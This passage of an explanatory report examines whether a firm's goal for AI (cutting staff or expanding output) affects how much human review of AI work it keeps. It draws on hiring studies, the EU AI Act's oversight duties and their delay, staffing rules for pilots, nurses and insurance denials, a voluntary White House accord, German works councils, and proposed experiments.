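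Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy or earlier overhiring could explain much of the fall elsewhere, since AI-exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT. None of these studies can test the last step of the loop, because a beginner turned away in 2023 would not yet have become an expert even if hired.

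In 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to replace about 7,800 back-office jobs within five years and planned to slow or pause hiring for such roles. But in February 2026 the company's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. She argued that firms that stop hiring beginners will later run short of mid-level managers and have to recruit them from competitors at a higher cost.

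IBM did not say how many people it would hire under the plan, so even tripled hiring may still be small. It also changed what beginners do. New staff in human resources, for example, step in when a chatbot falls short and correct its answers. This is human oversight, but these staff will become experts only if they also learn to handle cases that never reach the chatbot.

LaMoreaux's argument also shows why other firms may not follow. Training a beginner costs money for years, and a competitor can then hire her away. Whatever its goal for AI, each firm gains if another firm does the training.

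### Is there evidence of "capability debt"?

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm can keep its output high while losing people who understand the work. AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the people who used to do it, and they hire less. The firm then has fewer people who can review the work, repair it or teach it. Rohde calls this "capability debt" because the firm keeps up its output today by using up skills it will need later.

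The paper is, by its own description, a conceptual synthesis, and it contains no new data. Its strongest evidence is a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial supports the claim that people misjudge how much AI helps them. It does not show that anyone lost skill, and it tested AI from early 2025, which was much weaker than today's. Balepur and colleagues' study of students is better evidence that good output can hide poor understanding.

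Rohde argues, but does not demonstrate, that staff cuts then weaken a firm. He cites reports of falling demand for junior developers, but admits that the labour-market studies he uses do not isolate junior software jobs. He also compares AI with old government computer systems that few people can still maintain. Those systems show that expertise can run out, but they became hard to maintain as their programming languages aged, not because AI did the work.

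Rohde accepts that AI can help well-run teams whose members still review its work, but says the risk changes once firms use AI to justify having fewer people. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare firms that cut staff with firms that didn't. A researcher could make that comparison by giving both kinds of firm the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, and measuring how long each firm takes to recover from a failure its AI can't fix.

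A firm may also never need the skills it has lost if AI becomes good enough to check and repair its own work. Rohde replies that AI might not improve that much, partly because developers could run short of human-written training data. This reply is weak given AI's progress since then. A better reply is that a firm can't know in advance which skills it will need, and that replacing an expert takes years.

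Rohde's mechanism does not require a staff cut. An expanding firm has the same debt if its forty clerks approve claims they could no longer decide on their own, and the debt would not be visible in its headcount.

### Does growth protect understanding?

A firm that uses AI to grow avoids the sudden loss of understanding that comes with dismissals, and it has a reason to keep hiring beginners. But growth does not keep people in practice, so they can still lose their understanding of the work.

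Growth can also lead people to learn new things. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Many said they had learned new skills by doing so. But a developer who needs AI to do a task is less able to tell when the AI has done it badly. Choudhuri similarly argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgment.

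People seem to keep or gain understanding when they do part of the thinking themselves. The programmers who asked AI about concepts and the students who got hints from it still learned. People who are already experts can do the same by working some cases without AI.

This need not take much time. Under either goal, each of the insurer's clerks handles a hundred claims a week and has 24 minutes for each. If a clerk decided five of them without AI, at the old pace of 48 minutes each, she would still have almost 23 minutes for each of the others. The insurer could also compare her five decisions with the AI system's to help estimate how often the system is wrong. It would get 200 such comparisons a week with forty clerks and 100 with twenty.

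Nobody knows whether five claims a week would be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas, but the Japanese doctors, who also kept working without it, did not get worse. The insurer would have to find out by regularly testing its clerks without the system, as the EDPS checklist recommends.

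## Does something other than the goal decide how much oversight stays?

The Mayo Clinic and Duolingo both used AI while they were growing. Mayo's radiologists still interpret its scans, but Duolingo reportedly kept only a couple of people per team to check its AI's output. A shared goal can't explain that difference. A missed tumour can kill a patient, whereas an odd sentence in a Korean lesson does little harm. Licensing laws also govern medicine but not language apps. The task, the law or the harm an error can do may therefore determine how much a firm checks its AI's work, whatever its goal.

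The type of work a firm does could create a false link between its goal and its oversight. Suppose a researcher compares 100 firms that use AI to cut staff with 100 that use it to expand. Firms with routine work review 10% of their AI's outputs and firms with complex work review 50%, regardless of their goal. If 80 of the staff-cutting firms do routine work but only 20 of the expanding ones do, the staff-cutting firms will review 18% on average and the expanding firms 42%. Aiming to expand will seem to more than double the share of outputs reviewed, although the goal has no effect. Statisticians call the type of work a confounder here because it is linked to both the goal and the oversight.

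The law can be a confounder too. If a hospital must have a doctor sign every scan report, buying AI won't save it the doctor's wages, so its managers have a reason to talk about doing more or better work instead of saving money. The legal rule would then explain both the stated goal and the doctor's checking.

The harm an error causes is a weaker explanation for how much oversight stays, unless we consider who bears that harm. A wrong refusal can hurt the patient without costing the insurer anything, so a firm's own losses from mistakes probably predict how much it checks better than the total harm does.

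### A survey experiment on the task

In an experiment with 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026, Rost and Stephany (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026) found that managers treat tasks differently. The managers read about a hypothetical long-term need for more capacity. A randomly chosen half read that the extra work was standardised, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The other half read that the work still suited beginners but required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated two things from 1 to 5.

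| | Standardised tasks | Complex tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a beginner | 3.21 | About 2.67 | −0.54 |
| Importance of a person reviewing the AI's results | 4.32 | About 4.47 | +0.15 |

Task complexity seems to have changed managers' hiring plans much more than their view of review, but the rating scale exaggerates the difference. Managers already rated review at 4.32 out of 5 for simple tasks, so that rating could rise by only 0.68. Complexity raised it by about a fifth of that amount and lowered the hiring rating by about a quarter of the amount it could have fallen.

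Managers can also rate review as important without committing any time to it. The questionnaire had no question about how many hours the firm would set aside for review, and a manager who ticks 5 may still allow only ten seconds a case.

The experiment did not vary the firm's goal. Every manager imagined a firm that needed more capacity, which is closer to expanding output than to cutting staff. The results therefore show that the task affects oversight, but they can't show whether the goal does too. They also measure intentions, and come from only about 12% of the firms that the researchers contacted.

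Before reading about the imaginary tasks, managers said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years. Almost two-thirds expected no effect. For beginners, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% more. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to judge the AI's work, but the answers contradicted that prediction. German managers value human review highly but, on balance, don't plan to hire the people who could do it. They may expect existing staff to do it, which would require freeing some of those people's time.

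A firm's finances are another possible confounder, because a firm that is short of money has a reason to cut staff and a separate reason to spend less on checking. Among firms whose revenue was falling and who expected it to keep falling, 42% thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. But about 40% of firms with rising revenue also expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI, while 11% expected to hire more.

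### What the EU's AI Act requires

A firm's goal would matter less if the law fixed how much checking the firm had to do, but the EU's AI Act mostly leaves that choice to the firm. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use those systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk.

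Article 26 sets no number of people and no minimum review time. It preserves the user's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the oversight measures. Like Article 14, it would let our insurer choose between twenty clerks and forty.

The requirements still rule out some practices. Poland's job centres would have struggled to show that their advisers had authority, because some managers forbade advisers to override the algorithm. A regulator could also argue that a reviewer with a few seconds per case lacks "support", but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

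No court is likely to settle this soon, because the EU has postponed these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

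The EU's amended AI Act still requires oversight by competent people with authority (Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a reprint of the July 2026 text). But the EU weakened the duty on firms to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Firms now only have to take measures to support its development, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

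Some firms may comply only on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams assume an organisational chart is enough to document human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for the AI system, but not whether that person has time to review its decisions.

### Rules that fix the number of people

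Other laws and agreements limit an employer's choice of staffing more directly, or at least try to.

| Rule | Number of people | Time per decision | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Two for remote biometric identification, otherwise none set | None set | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| EU rule for large airliners | At least two pilots | None set | Yes |
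| California's nurse ratios | One nurse for at most five patients on general wards | None set, though the ratio limits workload | Yes |
| California's rule on medical denials | A qualified clinician for each denial | None set | Yes |
| White House accord | "An internal team" of any size | None set | No |

#### Two pilots

EU rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. The aviation industry has been interested in letting one of them fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, managed a research project on this idea, which included surveys, workshops and simulator experiments. The project concluded that, with current cockpits, the evidence was not enough to show that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA would need more research and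 new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

The unsolved problems with having a lone pilot included tiredness, grogginess after a rest, toilet breaks and detecting that the pilot had lost consciousness. A lone pilot also has nobody to cross-check her actions, which is the problem most relevant to AI review.

EASA has kept the second pilot because nobody has shown that flying with one is safe, though it did not conclude that doing so is dangerous. By contrast, the people who wanted a second operator for startups at BP's Texas City refinery had to persuade managers, and they failed. EASA also wants evidence that new cockpit technology helps in two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews, whereas the US Navy often cut sailors before its new technology arrived.

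Crew rules can change as equipment improves. Large jets once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new models did not need a third crew member for safety. We can't easily measure how many accidents the two-pilot rule prevents, because no large airliners fly with one pilot for comparison. Having two pilots also doesn't guarantee that the crew will understand a problem, since each 737 MAX that crashed had two.

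#### Nurses and patients

Nurse ratios are easier to evaluate, because some hospitals had to add nurses when the rules came in and others did not. California has set minimum ratios since 2004, and since 2005 a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward may have at most five patients. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues found in "The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes" (2012) that the law led hospitals below the standard to reduce the number of patients per nurse. But patient safety, as the study measured it, did not improve at those hospitals relative to others.

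A later study in Queensland, Australia, was more favourable. The state limited wards in 27 public hospitals to an average of four patients per nurse by day and seven by night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021, *The Lancet*) compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule did not cover. Patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% where the rule applied and did not change significantly elsewhere. The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

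The two studies used different measures of harm, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nurses also do much more than check other people's work, so neither result shows how many AI errors an extra reviewer would catch. The California study does show that a rule can reliably change staffing without measurably improving safety.

When a firm uses AI, a required minimum number of staff mainly limits staff cuts, while a required ratio of staff to work limits cutting staff and taking on more work equally. If the law required our insurer to keep at least thirty clerks, it could not cut to twenty, but it could keep forty and take on 8,000 claims a week. If the law instead allowed at most a hundred claims per clerk per week, twenty clerks could handle only 2,000 claims and forty only 4,000. The two-pilot rule works like a ratio because it applies to every flight, so an airline that doubles its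 flights needs twice as many pilots on duty.

#### A clinician for every denial

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when they review requests for care, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

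Before the new law, the state already required a qualified clinician to make such denials. The law mainly adds explicit limits on AI and a clearer description of what the clinician has to consider. It sets no minimum review time. A doctor who approves a denial in a second or two is very unlikely to have considered the patient's history, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to prove it.

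The law restricts denials but not approvals, so an insurer can let AI approve care automatically. That could protect patients without adding reviewers. If properly reviewing a test costs more than the test itself, the insurer will save money by approving it. A researcher who counted only the insurer's doctors would miss this effect. There is still little evidence on whether denials have fallen or reviews have become more careful since the law took effect.

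### A voluntary accord and workers' bargaining power

Six American AI companies promised to set up internal checks when they signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, "empower an internal team" to make sure that this monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

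The accord set no dates, but at a White House meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

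The published commitments don't specify how many people the team needs or what it has the authority to stop, so two employees could make up a team. At least some of the six companies already had safety staff, so a company might meet the first deadline by renaming an existing group. The team's job is to check that controls on the models work, which doesn't necessarily include reading the code that AI agents write for the company. The accord could still improve oversight if an auditor found the team too small and the board committee acted on the finding.

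In Germany, employees have some legal power over staffing through the works councils they elect. An employer must inform the council about its staffing plans and any planned use of AI, and the council can call in an expert to assess the AI at the employer's expense. If a company with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts, it must negotiate with the council. The council can't veto the cuts, but it can usually force the company to compensate the people affected. It can therefore make a goal of cutting staff slower and more expensive to reach.

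Works councils have tried to go further. At a hospital in northern Germany, a conciliation board set minimum numbers of nurses to protect the nurses' own health. In 2018 a state labour court ruled that the board had no power to do this, and the works council lost its appeal the next year.

A works council's strongest power over oversight may be its right to approve technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. It could refuse a dashboard that ranks reviewers by speed, like the one at Cigna. But it could also refuse software that records how long each person spends on review, or a planted-error test that identifies individuals. To get approval for these, a firm would probably need to promise to use the results to improve the process and not to discipline anyone.

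### How could a study isolate the goal?

A researcher would need to compare workplaces that have different goals for AI but the same task, laws and industry. Suppose a large insurer plans to give the same AI system to all sixty of its claims offices. Thirty offices, chosen at random, keep their current volume of claims and move half their clerks to other departments. The other thirty keep all their clerks and take twice as many claims. Claims per clerk therefore double in both groups. The company tells the managers in each office their goal in the words it would use in public.

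For two years, the researcher records how long clerks spend on each claim, how often they override the system, and how many planted errors they catch, including both wrong refusals and wrong payments. Clerks also decide some old claims without AI, to test whether they still understand the work. If catch rates at similar offices have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, thirty offices in each group would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about seven points between the two goals.

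The same experiment could compare the effect of the goal with the effects of claim complexity and a minimum review time. Every office handles both simple and complex claims, so the researcher can compare catch rates on the two within each office. Half the offices in each group, chosen at random, would also have to spend at least ten minutes reviewing every refusal. If that rule raised the catch rate by twenty points and the goal changed it by two, the rule would matter far more. If the goal made a difference only in offices without the rule, a firm could protect review under either goal by adopting the rule.

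One insurer can't represent other industries, but a researcher could cover more of them by repeating the German survey with eight versions of the imaginary situation. The versions would combine two goals, two types of task, and the presence or absence of a legal duty to review. Managers would divide a fixed number of staff hours between producing and checking, so more review would mean less output. With as many respondents as Rost and Stephany had, about 700 managers would see each goal, and the comparison between goals would be roughly as precise as their comparison between tasks. The survey would still measure only what managers say they would do.

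The EU's new deadline makes it possible to study what firms do. A researcher could record firms' stated goals and review times now, then see how review changes after 2 December 2027. Within each firm, the researcher would compare systems that the law classes as high-risk with similar ones that it does not. Firms might prepare early or argue that a system isn't high-risk, which would make the comparison less reliable. Suppose staff-cutting firms now spend three minutes reviewing each high-risk decision and expanding firms spend five. If the law raised both to six minutes while review of other systems stayed the same, it would have removed the difference between the two groups. If it raised them to five and seven, the difference would remain, and the researcher would still have to find out whether the firms' goals or something else about them explained it.
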